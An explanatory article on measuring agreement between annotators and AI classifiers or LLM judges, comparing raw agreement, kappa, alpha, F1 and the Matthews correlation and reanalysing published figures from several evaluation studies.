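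The alpha of 0.80 for the perfect classifier is the square root of the 0.64 between annotators. If two sources are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂ and make independent mistakes, then

2A_o − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

With balanced classes, the left-hand side is alpha. Each annotator contributes a factor of 0.8 and a perfect classifier contributes a factor of 1, so alpha is 0.64 between two annotators and 0.8 between an annotator and the classifier.

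For two classes, the square-root relation holds for alpha if the annotators are equally accurate, make mistakes independently given the true label, and use each label as often as it truly occurs. The last condition often fails when a class is rare. In the earlier example with 1% harmful messages, alpha between the annotators is 0.14, and its square root is 0.38. But each annotator marks 5.9% of messages as harmful, so one annotator's kappa against the truth is only 0.26. The relation holds for the Matthews correlation without the last condition, and one annotator's Matthews correlation with the truth is 0.38.

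*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the unseen truth. The 90% example is consistent with this bound, since the perfect classifier scores 0.972 instead of 1 and the classifier that is 90% correct scores 0.878. But the bound needs an assumption about the mistakes, because a classifier that repeats the mistakes in the combined labels scores higher against those labels than against the truth.

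### Does agreement between annotators limit a model's score?

Many researchers have treated inter-annotator agreement as a ceiling on machine performance. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collected six statements of this idea and found that none cited a source. Some describe a limit on performance itself, such as Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim's claim that average agreement is an upper bound on "the accuracy of any classifier". Resnik and Lin instead say that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance".

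If the labels contain mistakes, a classifier may score very high by matching those mistakes. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) simulates the scores that a reasonable human would get on a dataset, and argues that a classifier above that level may be learning the dataset's noise. It concludes that a common dataset for detecting controversy was exhausted. Better comparisons would need more data.

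Boguslav and Cohen reject the idea that inter-annotator agreement is a ceiling on system performance. They found six papers that reported 20 systems scoring above inter-annotator agreement, with a median agreement of 0.75 and a median system score of 0.836. However, most of these comparisons are between a system's F1 and an agreement score such as kappa. They argue that this is justified because kappa approaches F1 when the negatives both annotators agree on can't be counted. That argument works for marking names in clinical notes, but not for deciding whether someone is lying or whether a learner stressed the right syllable, which are the tasks in two of the six papers. In the lying study, kappa between people ranged from 0.01 to 0.20.

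They also argue that the 20 results aren't noise, because system scores and agreement correlate at 0.81. But they picked only systems that scored above agreement, which creates a correlation by itself. If two unrelated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we keep only the cases where the first is higher, the correlation among those cases is 0.5.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) provides better evidence because it scores people and models with the same measures. In its simulation, each item has a single feature that determines how likely an annotator is to call it positive. Two annotators each label half of 1,000 training items, and both label 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on the combined labels then predicts the test labels.

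Over 100 runs, the model had an average F1 of 0.67 against the simulated annotators, who had 0.58 against each other. Kappa was 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and 0.16 between the annotators. The model scores higher because it always gives the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes give the other one. Its kappa is a little below 0.40, the square root of 0.16, at least partly because the annotators' deviations cluster on the same borderline items, so they aren't independent. Both annotators follow the same rule, so the results apply equally to one person who labels everything twice, which means a model can agree with a person more than that person agrees with themselves.

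Richie and colleagues then varied how randomly the annotators label, how much their thresholds differ, how much relevant information the model lacks, and whether the model also labels randomly. The model beat the annotators in 46 of 54 settings. Its lead grew when the annotators' thresholds differed more, because it learned a compromise between them. In all eight settings where it did worse, the model lacked a feature that the annotators used, and in seven of them it also labelled randomly. We can't infer from this count how often real models beat annotators, because Richie and colleagues chose how much information to withhold so that both outcomes would occur.

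The simulations refute the claim that agreement between annotators limits a classifier's performance, but its measured score still has a ceiling. In the 90% example, that ceiling is 0.90 against one annotator and 0.972 against a majority of three. Both are above the inter-annotator agreement of 0.82. A model that scores between 0.82 and 0.90 against one annotator can therefore be better than the annotators.

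### When annotators make the same mistakes

This reasoning assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. With two classes, if two annotators who are each 90% correct get the same 10% of items wrong, they agree on everything. A perfect classifier then scores 0.90 against either of them, while a classifier that learned their shared mistakes could score 1. More generally, a perfect classifier scores below inter-annotator agreement whenever the annotators share more than half of their mistakes.

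Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used simulations to compare random and systematic disagreement. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, added annotation errors, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. Because they had created the data, they could score the network against both the annotators' labels and the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of annotator error, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1.

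When the annotators' errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the annotators' labels. It did not learn these errors because they had no pattern, and some of its correct answers counted as wrong because the test labels contained errors. Low reliability therefore understated the network's performance.

The result reversed when annotators overused one label. The network learned the habit, and repeating it on the test items was scored as correct. The kappa at which this began to inflate accuracy depended on how well the feature predicted the true label. With a very strong relationship, inflation began below a kappa of about 0.55. With a moderate or strong one, it began at values between 0.67 and 0.80, which many researchers tolerate. With a weak one, it could begin above 0.80, so even a high kappa does not rule out inflated accuracy. Using alpha instead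 of kappa made little difference.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related. A relationship would suggest a pattern that a classifier could learn. The test can't work with two classes, because one annotator's label on a disputed item always determines the other's. They also warn that the test can miss patterns when few items are labelled by both annotators.

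### 95.7% with the model and 92.6% between people

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the reasoning of AI agents on scientific tasks. The model marked steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and then the links between them. Three experts checked a sample of 25 records. They agreed with each other on 92.6% of labels and with the model on 95.7%. The paper concludes that the model performs within the range of human expert judgement.

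Cohen's kappa between the experts was only 0.067. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute this to the large share of "correct" judgements and report a PABAK of 0.853 as a correction. But PABAK only rescales raw agreement, so any doubt about raw agreement also applies to PABAK.

The label "correct" suggests that the experts reviewed the model's labels and accepted or rejected each one, rather than labeling the records from scratch. Agreement with the model would then be the share of labels an expert accepted. The published figures fit this reading closely. On the reasoning steps, the first expert agreed with the model on 92.8% of about 540 labels and the second on 99.3%, which would mean 39 and 4 rejections. If the experts never rejected the same label, they would disagree on 43 labels, agree on 92.1% and have a kappa of about −0.01. The paper reports agreement of 92.1% and a kappa of −0.014.

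On this reading, the model is a rater that always answers "correct", so its kappa with any expert is 0. It still has an advantage in raw agreement, because an expert disagrees with the model only on the labels that expert rejects, while two experts disagree on every label that only one of them rejects. If the experts never rejected the same label, they would disagree with each other twice as often as with the model, on average. They agree more with each other than with the model only if they share more than half of their rejections, which is also the threshold for shared mistakes in the 90% example.

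The second expert rejected only about five labels in all, so the near-zero kappas don't prove that the experts were careless. The figures imply that the first expert also rejected all three steps that the third rejected. The raw figures support the claim that experts accepted most of the model's labels, since the lowest acceptance rate was 87.1%, for the first expert on links. They don't show that the model labels as well as an expert would, or that experts would label the records as consistently without seeing its answers. To test that, researchers would need to have experts label the same records independently, then compare expert–expert agreement with expert–model agreement.

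### Replacing one annotator with the model

The simplest fair design is to remove one annotator and score both that person and the model against the remaining annotators, as Bulla and colleagues do. In the 90% example, the removed annotator and an equally good model both score 0.82 against each remaining annotator, and a perfect model scores 0.90, so the ranking is now correct.

A related design replaces one annotator with the model and recalculates alpha for the whole group. With three annotators who are each 90% correct, alpha is 0.64. Replacing one of them with a perfect classifier raises alpha to 0.75, and replacing one with a classifier that labels by coin flip lowers it to 0.21. A classifier that is also 90% correct leaves it at 0.64.

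He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replace each annotator in turn and test whether alpha stays within a margin based on the difference between two human groups. They tried GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on judgements of whether political statements were true, with random labels as a control:

| Data | Annotators in group | Margin | Alpha, people only | Alpha with model | Alpha with random labels |
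|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 19 | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 |
| Political statements | 43 | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

The model passed on the films but failed on the political statements. He and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of fact-checking, but the results in the table have another possible explanation. One annotator among 43 takes part in less than 5% of all pairs, so even random labels lower alpha by only 0.008, far less than the margin. Random labels came closer to passing (p = 0.092) than the model did (p = 0.155). The p-values also depend on how many times the researchers resample the data, so more resampling can lower them without any new labels.

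*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares a model with one human annotator at a time. For each item, the test checks whether the model or that annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators, and a tie counts as a win for both. The model beats the annotator if its win rate is significantly higher than the annotator's win rate minus ε, an allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The model passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it beats at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompt.

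The allowance, ε, has a large effect on the result. With three annotators who are each 90% correct and an ε of 0.1, a model that is right on only 78% of items would pass if the sample were large enough. Ties also push the rates up, so a model exactly as good as the annotators would have a rate of 0.93 and a coin-flipper would have 0.64.

For ordinary classification, the test uses raw agreement, so a useless model can pass when the labels are skewed. Suppose that 10% of messages are harmful, three annotators are each right 95% of the time, and a model always answers "not harmful". The held-out annotator agrees with the other two more than the model does on 8.6% of messages, the model agrees with them more on 4.1%, and the rest are ties. The difference of 4.5 percentage points is smaller than an ε of 0.1 (10 points), so the model passes if there are enough messages. If only 1% of messages are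 harmful, it passes even with an ε of 0. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test for imbalanced labels.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests a model by its effect on alpha. It resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and calculates alpha, then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates alpha again. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − alpha), in at least 95% of the resamples. Because the test replaces individual labels rather than whole annotators, different people can label different items.

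In the 90% example, the allowed loss is 0.036, and a model must label about 87% of items correctly to pass. The model that never answers "harmful" fails at 10% prevalence because it lowers alpha from 0.61 to 0.26. At 1% prevalence, it would narrowly pass on a large enough sample, because alpha between the annotators is only 0.14 and the allowed loss is larger. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, random labels began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1.

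One study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 49 of those the model raised alpha. Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on how well people agreed. Every model passed on one set of texts with a human alpha of 0.72, but on another set, about loneliness, human alpha was 0.90 and no model kept it above 0.61.

None of these designs can detect mistakes that the annotators share. If every annotator gave the same wrong labels to a tenth of the items and agreed on the rest, human alpha would be 1 and the allowed loss would be 0. A model that labeled every item correctly would lower alpha and fail Omar and colleagues' test, while a model that copied the mistakes would keep alpha at 1 and look better. Detecting shared mistakes requires labels from outside the group. Omar and colleagues had such labels for one image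 dataset, on which the average annotator was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

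## How far do raw scores overstate the agreement of AI judges with people?

Researchers and companies now use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, because there are too many for people to read. Before relying on a judge, they usually check how often its verdicts match human ones on a sample. In a common format, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

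Much of this practice goes back to a 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of answers. They calculated agreement both with ties, where random verdicts would match about a third of the votes, and without ties, where they would match half. The widely quoted figures, 85% between GPT-4 and people and 81% between people, leave ties out.

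### A gap of 34 to 41 points

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released up to April 2026 on three benchmarks. They used 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench; 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and 2,981 from RewardBench, where people chose one answer and rejected the other. Their raw measure is exact match, the share of pairs on which the judge gives the human label.

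On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than Cohen's kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa, scored 0.849 on exact match and 0.511 on kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to exact match not correcting for chance agreement, and they recommend reporting kappa or alpha as the main metric.

Chance correction alone can't produce a gap this large. The paper puts expected agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, so by the gap formula, the gap should be half the disagreement rate. Gemini's disagreement rate is 0.151, so its gap should be about 8 points instead of 34, and its kappa would be 0.77.

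### Ties account for almost half of the gap

Exact match leaves out the pairs that people called ties, but kappa includes them. The paper doesn't say this about kappa outright, but it describes the labels as A, B and tie, and its scores are inconsistent with a kappa that excludes ties. If kappa covered only the pairs with a winner, an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511 would require an expected agreement of 0.69. About 81% of the winning answers would then have to be in the same position, yet the paper describes the labels as balanced.

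With three balanced labels, a kappa of 0.511 implies raw agreement of 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.511, or about 0.67. Gemini's score therefore falls about 17 points when ties count and another 16 after correction for chance.

The labels are probably not quite balanced, and the published scores allow a better estimate. Suppose that people call 22% of the pairs ties, that a judge never calls a tie, and that wins are split evenly between A and B. A judge with an exact match of 0.843 then agrees with people on 0.843 × 0.78 = 66% of all pairs. Its kappa would be 0.44 and its alpha 0.42, which are the published values for Claude Sonnet 4. The same assumptions reproduce the published kappa of 0.40 and alpha of 0.38 for GPT-4o-mini.

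Gemini 3.1 Pro must have labeled some comparisons as ties, because its kappa is higher than it could be without them. A tie rate of about 9% is consistent with both its kappa and its alpha.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, human ties left out | 0.843 | 0.849 |
| Agreement on all pairs (estimated) | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Kappa | 0.440 | 0.511 |
| Points lost by counting ties | 18 | 16 |
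| Points lost by correcting for chance | 22 | 18 |

Ties directly account for a little under half of the gap for both judges. They also increase the rest of the gap, because every tie a judge misses is a disagreement, and the correction for chance grows with the number of disagreements.

Other studies also find that AI judges tend not to declare ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared eight AI judges on chatbot answers containing advertising, notes that the judges differ widely in how often they declare ties, and that this changes both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

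Leaving out ties is reasonable if the only question is whether a judge picks the right winner. But then ties should be left out of kappa too, which would make it about 0.7 for Gemini. The published raw score covers only the clearer cases, while the published kappa covers all of them.

### Do balanced labels raise expected agreement?

The average gap was 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute this order to MT-Bench having balanced labels, which they wrongly say raise the agreement expected by chance. Balance keeps expected agreement at its minimum, which is one third for three labels and one half for two.

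RewardBench isn't an unbalanced case either. The researchers randomised the order of the two answers, so the preferred one was about equally likely to come first or second. If the labels are balanced on all three benchmarks, the gap formula predicts these averages:

| Benchmark | Labels | Mean exact match | Predicted gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 3 | 0.831 | 8 points | 38.6 points |
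| JudgeBench | 2 | 0.791 | 21 points | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 2 | 0.912 | 9 points | 10.2 points |

The formula's prediction is close to the actual gap on the two benchmarks where people could not declare a tie. Those two gaps differ mainly because judges make more than twice as many mistakes on JudgeBench as on the other. On MT-Bench, where people could declare a tie, the gap is more than four times the prediction.

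### Which judge is better?

Claude Sonnet 4 ranks 6th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench by exact match but 13th by kappa. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores lower than it on exact match (0.829 against 0.843) but slightly higher on kappa (0.447 against 0.440). By the same estimate as before, Gemini 2.5 Pro called about 4% of the pairs ties and Claude Sonnet 4 almost none. Recognising a tie raises a judge's kappa but not its exact match. These ranks could easily change, though, because neighbouring judges differ by only 0.007 in kappa on average.

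The top two judges on JudgeBench also change places:

| Judge | Exact match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.964 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.956 | 0.875 |

Chance correction can't explain this reversal. Both judges gave the correct answer on more than 95% of the pairs they were scored on, so their labels and their expected agreement were nearly the same. The exact-match scores can't have been computed on all 350 pairs, because no whole number of correct answers out of 350 rounds to 0.964 or 0.956.

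The scores would be consistent with each other if exact match excluded pairs on which the judge declared a tie or gave no usable verdict. With balanced labels, the excluded pairs would make up about 5% of the total for Gemini and 2% for Claude. Gemini would then be right on about 92% of all pairs and Claude on about 94%, so Claude would rank higher, as it does on kappa. As with ties on MT-Bench, the ranking depends on which pairs each measure covers.

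### Three measures on the same labels

Comparisons are simpler when every measure covers the same items. Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Pothen*, asked AI models to identify museum objects from photographs. A second model judged whether each predicted title, culture, period, origin and creator was compatible with the museum's record. The researchers tested four candidate judges against 3,187 human labels:

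| Judge | Accuracy | F1, "compatible" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.895 | 0.882 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.878 | 0.860 | 0.753 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.860 | 0.843 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.683 |

Judging by the best judge's accuracy and F1, about 45% of the labels were "compatible". Because the two labels are almost equally common, accuracy exceeds kappa by almost exactly the disagreement rate. F1 is slightly below accuracy because "compatible" is the less common label. All three measures rank the judges in the same order.

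Running the judge again matters more here than the choice of measure. When Jiang and colleagues used DeepSeek to score the full benchmark, its verdicts changed on 145 of the 3,187 labelled fields. Its accuracy fell to 0.881 and its kappa to 0.759, barely above GPT-4.1-mini's 0.753 from the first round.

Class balance matters more when the fields are taken separately. The two human annotators agreed on 89.9% of judgements about origin and 89.4% of those about creators, but their kappas were only 0.798 and 0.766. Only about 35% of the creator labels were "compatible", which made chance agreement more likely. An overall score can also hide differences between easy and disputed items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of studies that report a single alpha between a judge and pooled human ratings.

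*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a similar gap on a smaller sample. Six people and an AI judge labelled whether 90 chatbot responses broke a given rule, with two people labelling each response. The judge agreed with individual people on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71, and the people agreed with each other on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. The 2.2-point difference in raw agreement equals two responses out of 90, so the sample is too small to show whether the judge or the people were more consistent.

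### When nearly every verdict is the same

Safety judgements are often heavily skewed, because most responses are harmless or almost none are refusals. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges give the same verdict on a response after translation (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*). They had no human labels, so their scores measure consistency, not agreement with people. One set contained 300 responses, each in six languages, to requests for things like financial advice. The judges decided, among other things, whether each response was safe and whether it was a refusal.

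The researchers report raw agreement beside alpha for two reasons. Skewed labels can make alpha low even when verdicts nearly always match, and alpha becomes unstable when one label dominates. Raw agreement can then help readers tell inconsistent judging from the effects of class imbalance. These are some of their results:

| Judge | Question | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | Refusal? | 99.89% | 0.00 |
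| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Refusal? | 99.88% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Refusal? | 100% | undefined |
| Command-A | Safe? | 98.67% | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Safe? | 80.04% | 0.58 |

The first two rows have nearly the same raw agreement but very different alphas. A single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts would produce Command-A's scores. It would have counted one response as a refusal in one language but not in the other five. Gemini's scores are consistent with seven "yes" verdicts, six on the translations of one response and one on a different response.

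If these counts are right, the difference between an alpha of 0 and one of 0.86 is due to a single refusal that Gemini detected in every language. The sample had too few refusals to show whether either judge can identify them consistently, even with raw agreement near 100%. The number of "yes" verdicts would be more informative than alpha or raw agreement.

On safety, Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest raw agreement of the six judges but the highest alpha. It called most of the responses unsafe, while judges such as Command-A called nearly all of them safe. A judge that gives almost every response the same label can have high raw agreement even if it rarely distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones.

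*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI judges with each other. Three small models decided whether a medical chatbot's answer told the patient to (1) manage symptoms at home, (2) seek medical care, or (3) get lab tests or see a specialist. The average kappa was 0.118. Only the third question combined high raw agreement (96% to 98%) with low kappa. On the other two, raw agreement was as low as 16%.

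| Judges | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | Tests or specialist? | 97.58% | 0.000 |
| Llama and Qwen | Tests or specialist? | 96.22% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | Tests or specialist? | 96.24% | 0.375 |
| Llama and OLMo | Manage at home? | 31.08% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | Manage at home? | 79.00% | 0.480 |

Llama labeled almost every answer on managing symptoms "yes" and almost every answer on tests and specialists "no". Its kappa is therefore near 0, but its raw agreement with another judge can be 31% or 98%, because raw agreement roughly equals how often that judge gives Llama's usual label.

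Raw agreement misses a difference between the second and third rows. OLMo and Qwen agree no more often than Llama and Qwen, but they sometimes label the same answers as recommending tests or a specialist. If Llama never said "yes" on this question, then OLMo said "yes" on about 2.4% of answers, Qwen on 3.8%, and both on about 1.2%. That gives an F1 of about 0.39 for "yes", close to the pair's kappa of 0.375, as expected for a rare class.

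### Raw and corrected scores in healthcare

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges on medical tasks. Median raw agreement with experts was 0.83 across 13 studies (range 0.66 to 0.96), and median kappa was 0.78 across 10 studies (range 0.59 to 0.88).

These medians differ by only 5 points, but they can't be used to estimate how much correcting for chance lowers agreement, because they come from different sets of studies. The studies that reported kappa may have had easier tasks or better judges. A judge with 0.83 agreement on two evenly balanced labels would have a kappa of 0.66, which is 17 points lower.

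One study in the review reported a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Li and colleagues cite it as an example of what happens when one rating dominates. However, the two scores imply an expected agreement of 0.51, about what two evenly used labels would give. A gap of 21 points is therefore not evidence of skew by itself, although one rating could still dominate if the scale had more than two levels.

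The choice of agreement standard and test items moved the scores by more than this. One judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. Both figures are raw agreement, but the first standard is much easier to meet when experts disagree. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked unaltered medical concepts and 0.24 when it checked concepts the researchers had altered. A coefficient from ordinary items may therefore be a poor guide to how well a judge catches errors.

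### High agreement does not make a judge valid

An AI judge can give almost identical verdicts across repeated runs even when many of those verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons several times, calculated alpha across the runs, and then swapped the order of the two answers. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.979, but swapping the order changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs, and its kappa with the correct answers was only 0.289. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and changed 12% of its verdicts after a swap.

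The researchers call this a paradox, but repeated runs can't reveal a preference for one position if the order of the answers never changes. The researchers also set the models to give their most likely output each time, which makes repeated verdicts more alike. The high alphas show that the verdicts are stable, which would also be true of a judge that always picked the first answer.

Zheng and colleagues suggested asking the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and declaring a tie unless the same answer wins both times. This keeps position bias from deciding the winner, but it turns inconsistent verdicts into ties. A score that leaves out the judge's ties would omit those inconsistent verdicts.

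High agreement with people isn't enough either if the judge favours one of the systems it compares. Suppose two chatbots each give 1,000 answers, and people find half of each chatbot's answers acceptable. The judge accepts 80 of the first chatbot's unacceptable answers, perhaps because they are long, rejects 80 of the second's acceptable ones, and agrees with people on the rest.

| | People | Judge |
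|---|---|---|
| First chatbot, acceptable answers | 50% | 58% |
| Second chatbot, acceptable answers | 50% | 42% |

The judge agrees with people on 92% of all answers, F1 is 0.92 for both labels, and kappa and alpha are both 0.84. These are the same scores as in the balanced table of harmful messages. Yet the judge finds a difference of 16 points between two chatbots that people rate as equally good, and that difference would be statistically significant. None of the agreement measures can reveal this problem, because they don't depend on which chatbot wrote each answer.

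In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to measure how often a biased judge makes equally good systems appear different. A properly calibrated test would report a difference in 5% of cases. On rating scales, false positives were most common when the intraclass correlation or weighted kappa between judge and people was 0.80 to 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect. The rate returned to about 5% only above 0.99. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error gives a test more power to detect any difference in its scores, including one caused by the judge's bias.

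For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk of false positives, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them about 37% of the time. Arawjo chose the biases for the simulations, so 37% is not an estimate for judges in general. Still, a judge can pass a common threshold for kappa and produce scores that are unsafe to use in a significance test.

A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In an example with synthetic data, Arawjo imagines a student who tests whether new style rules improve an AI's written feedback. The judge has an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with human ratings, but it scores longer feedback higher, and the new rules make the feedback shorter. On a 25-point scale, the judge scores the new version 0.08 points lower, although the true gain is 1.5 points. The student then rates 15 randomly chosen items in each version by hand and uses those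 ratings to estimate and remove the judge's bias. The corrected gain is 1.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

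## Which measures should be reported, and how should they be read?

The right measure depends on what the labels are for, and most studies need more than one:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do the labels distinguish the items from one another? | Nominal alpha |
| Do both sources find the same members of a rare class? | F1 for that class |
| How often are labels wrong on data with a known class mix? | Accuracy |
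| Do two people mark the same names or phrases in a text? | F1 |
| How far apart are the labels when they have an order? | Interval alpha |

Accuracy can change with the class mix even when the recall for each class stays the same, so researchers should report those recalls too. Readers can then recalculate accuracy for the class mix in their own data. For example, if recall is 0.60 for harmful messages and 0.956 for harmless ones, accuracy is 0.92 when 10% of messages are harmful and 0.78 when half are.

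Researchers disagree about whether to measure agreement between annotators with alpha or Cohen's kappa. Vanbelle and colleagues advise kappa when the same observers judge every patient, because it allows for differences in rating style. Artstein and Poesio prefer alpha or pi for testing guidelines, since other people may label the rest of the data. They still see a use for kappa, because when two analysts both recommend a stock, their agreement is more convincing if one is an optimist and the other a pessimist than if they are like-minded. But this is a reason to trust the items on which the two agree, and it doesn't make either analyst's labels reliable. The choice matters less with more annotators. In an experiment with 18 of them, Artstein and Poesio found almost no difference between alpha and a version that used kappa's definition of chance.

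F1 is the usual choice for names or phrases, where nobody can count the joint negatives. Some researchers instead calculate kappa over single words. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, describe two objections: annotators mark whole phrases, and most words lie outside any phrase.

F1 on exact matches gives no credit for near misses. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders divide a text of 50 utterances into two segments and place the middle boundary one utterance apart. They agree on 48 utterances, but F1 for boundaries is 0.67 and pi is 0.65. Krippendorff's unitised alpha gives partial credit for overlapping phrases and corrects for chance. Klie and colleagues recommend reporting this alpha, at least alongside F1, but they found only one paper that used it for marking phrases.

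Interval alpha depends heavily on how researchers define the distance between labels. Artstein and Poesio asked annotators to mark the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to, then compared where the stretches began. Alpha was 0.998 when they counted positions from the start of the dialogue and 0.167 when they counted from the word. Annotators usually chose a stretch close to the word, so their choices were nearly identical on the scale of a whole dialogue. Researchers who report interval alpha should state the distances they used. Reporting nominal alpha as well shows how much the score depends on those distances.

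### Kappa or the Matthews correlation for classifiers?

In *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, Delgado and Tibau argue that kappa can rise as a classifier gets worse. They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which for two classes is the ordinary correlation between labels written as 0 and 1. If both sources call a items positive and d items negative, and b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, then

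MCC = (ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

One of their matrices has one correct positive, one correct negative, one false alarm and a growing number of missed positives. Their formulas give the values for MCC and kappa below, and pi follows from the same counts:

| Missed positives | Accuracy | MCC | Kappa | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | −0.30 | −0.21 | −0.43 |
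| 10 | 0.15 | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.69 |
| 100 | 0.02 | −0.49 | −0.02 | −0.96 |

Kappa falls at first and then rises back towards 0, even though the classifier gets every added item wrong. In the last row, 101 of the 103 reference labels are positive, compared with 2 of the classifier's. Random labelling at those rates would produce agreement on 4% of items, so the observed 2% is only slightly below chance. Pi keeps falling because half of the pooled labels are positive in every row, so its expected agreement stays at 50%.

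The example is weaker evidence against kappa than it looks. Kappa is negative in every reversal that Delgado and Tibau show, and no developer would choose between classifiers that do worse than chance. Developers also normally compare classifiers on the same test set, but the rows describe different ones because each missed positive adds a positive item to the reference.

But kappa and MCC can also disagree about useful classifiers on a single test set. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful:

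| Classifier | Harmful found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1, "harmful" | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.545 | 0.612 |
| Bold | 60 | 40 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.556 | 0.556 |

The cautious classifier scores higher on MCC, while the bold one scores slightly higher on kappa. With two classes and better-than-chance agreement, kappa is never above MCC. The cautious classifier marks far fewer messages than the reference does, which lowers its kappa more than its MCC. Which classifier is better depends on how harmful a missed message is compared with a false alarm, and neither coefficient takes that into account.

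Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* that even Chicco and colleagues, who promote MCC, don't consider it the best choice for comparing classifiers on different datasets, or when the class mix of the test data is unrepresentative.

The argument against kappa does not undermine alpha as a measure of annotator agreement. Delgado and Tibau prove that kappa and MCC are equal on any symmetric matrix, whatever the number of classes. The coincidence matrix used to compute alpha is always symmetric, so kappa and MCC both equal pi on it.

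On an ordinary confusion matrix, MCC is a poor choice for annotators who are supposed to apply the same guidelines, because it penalises differences in marking rates even less than kappa does. In the earlier example with 400 disputed messages, where A marks 700 messages and B marks 300 of those, pi is 0.20, kappa is 0.31 and MCC is 0.43.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Many researchers call labels reliable if alpha is at least 0.80, and draw only tentative conclusions from labels with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs come from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff proposed the lower one very cautiously, and that language researchers adopted both after Carletta repeated them in 1996. Krippendorff later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard".

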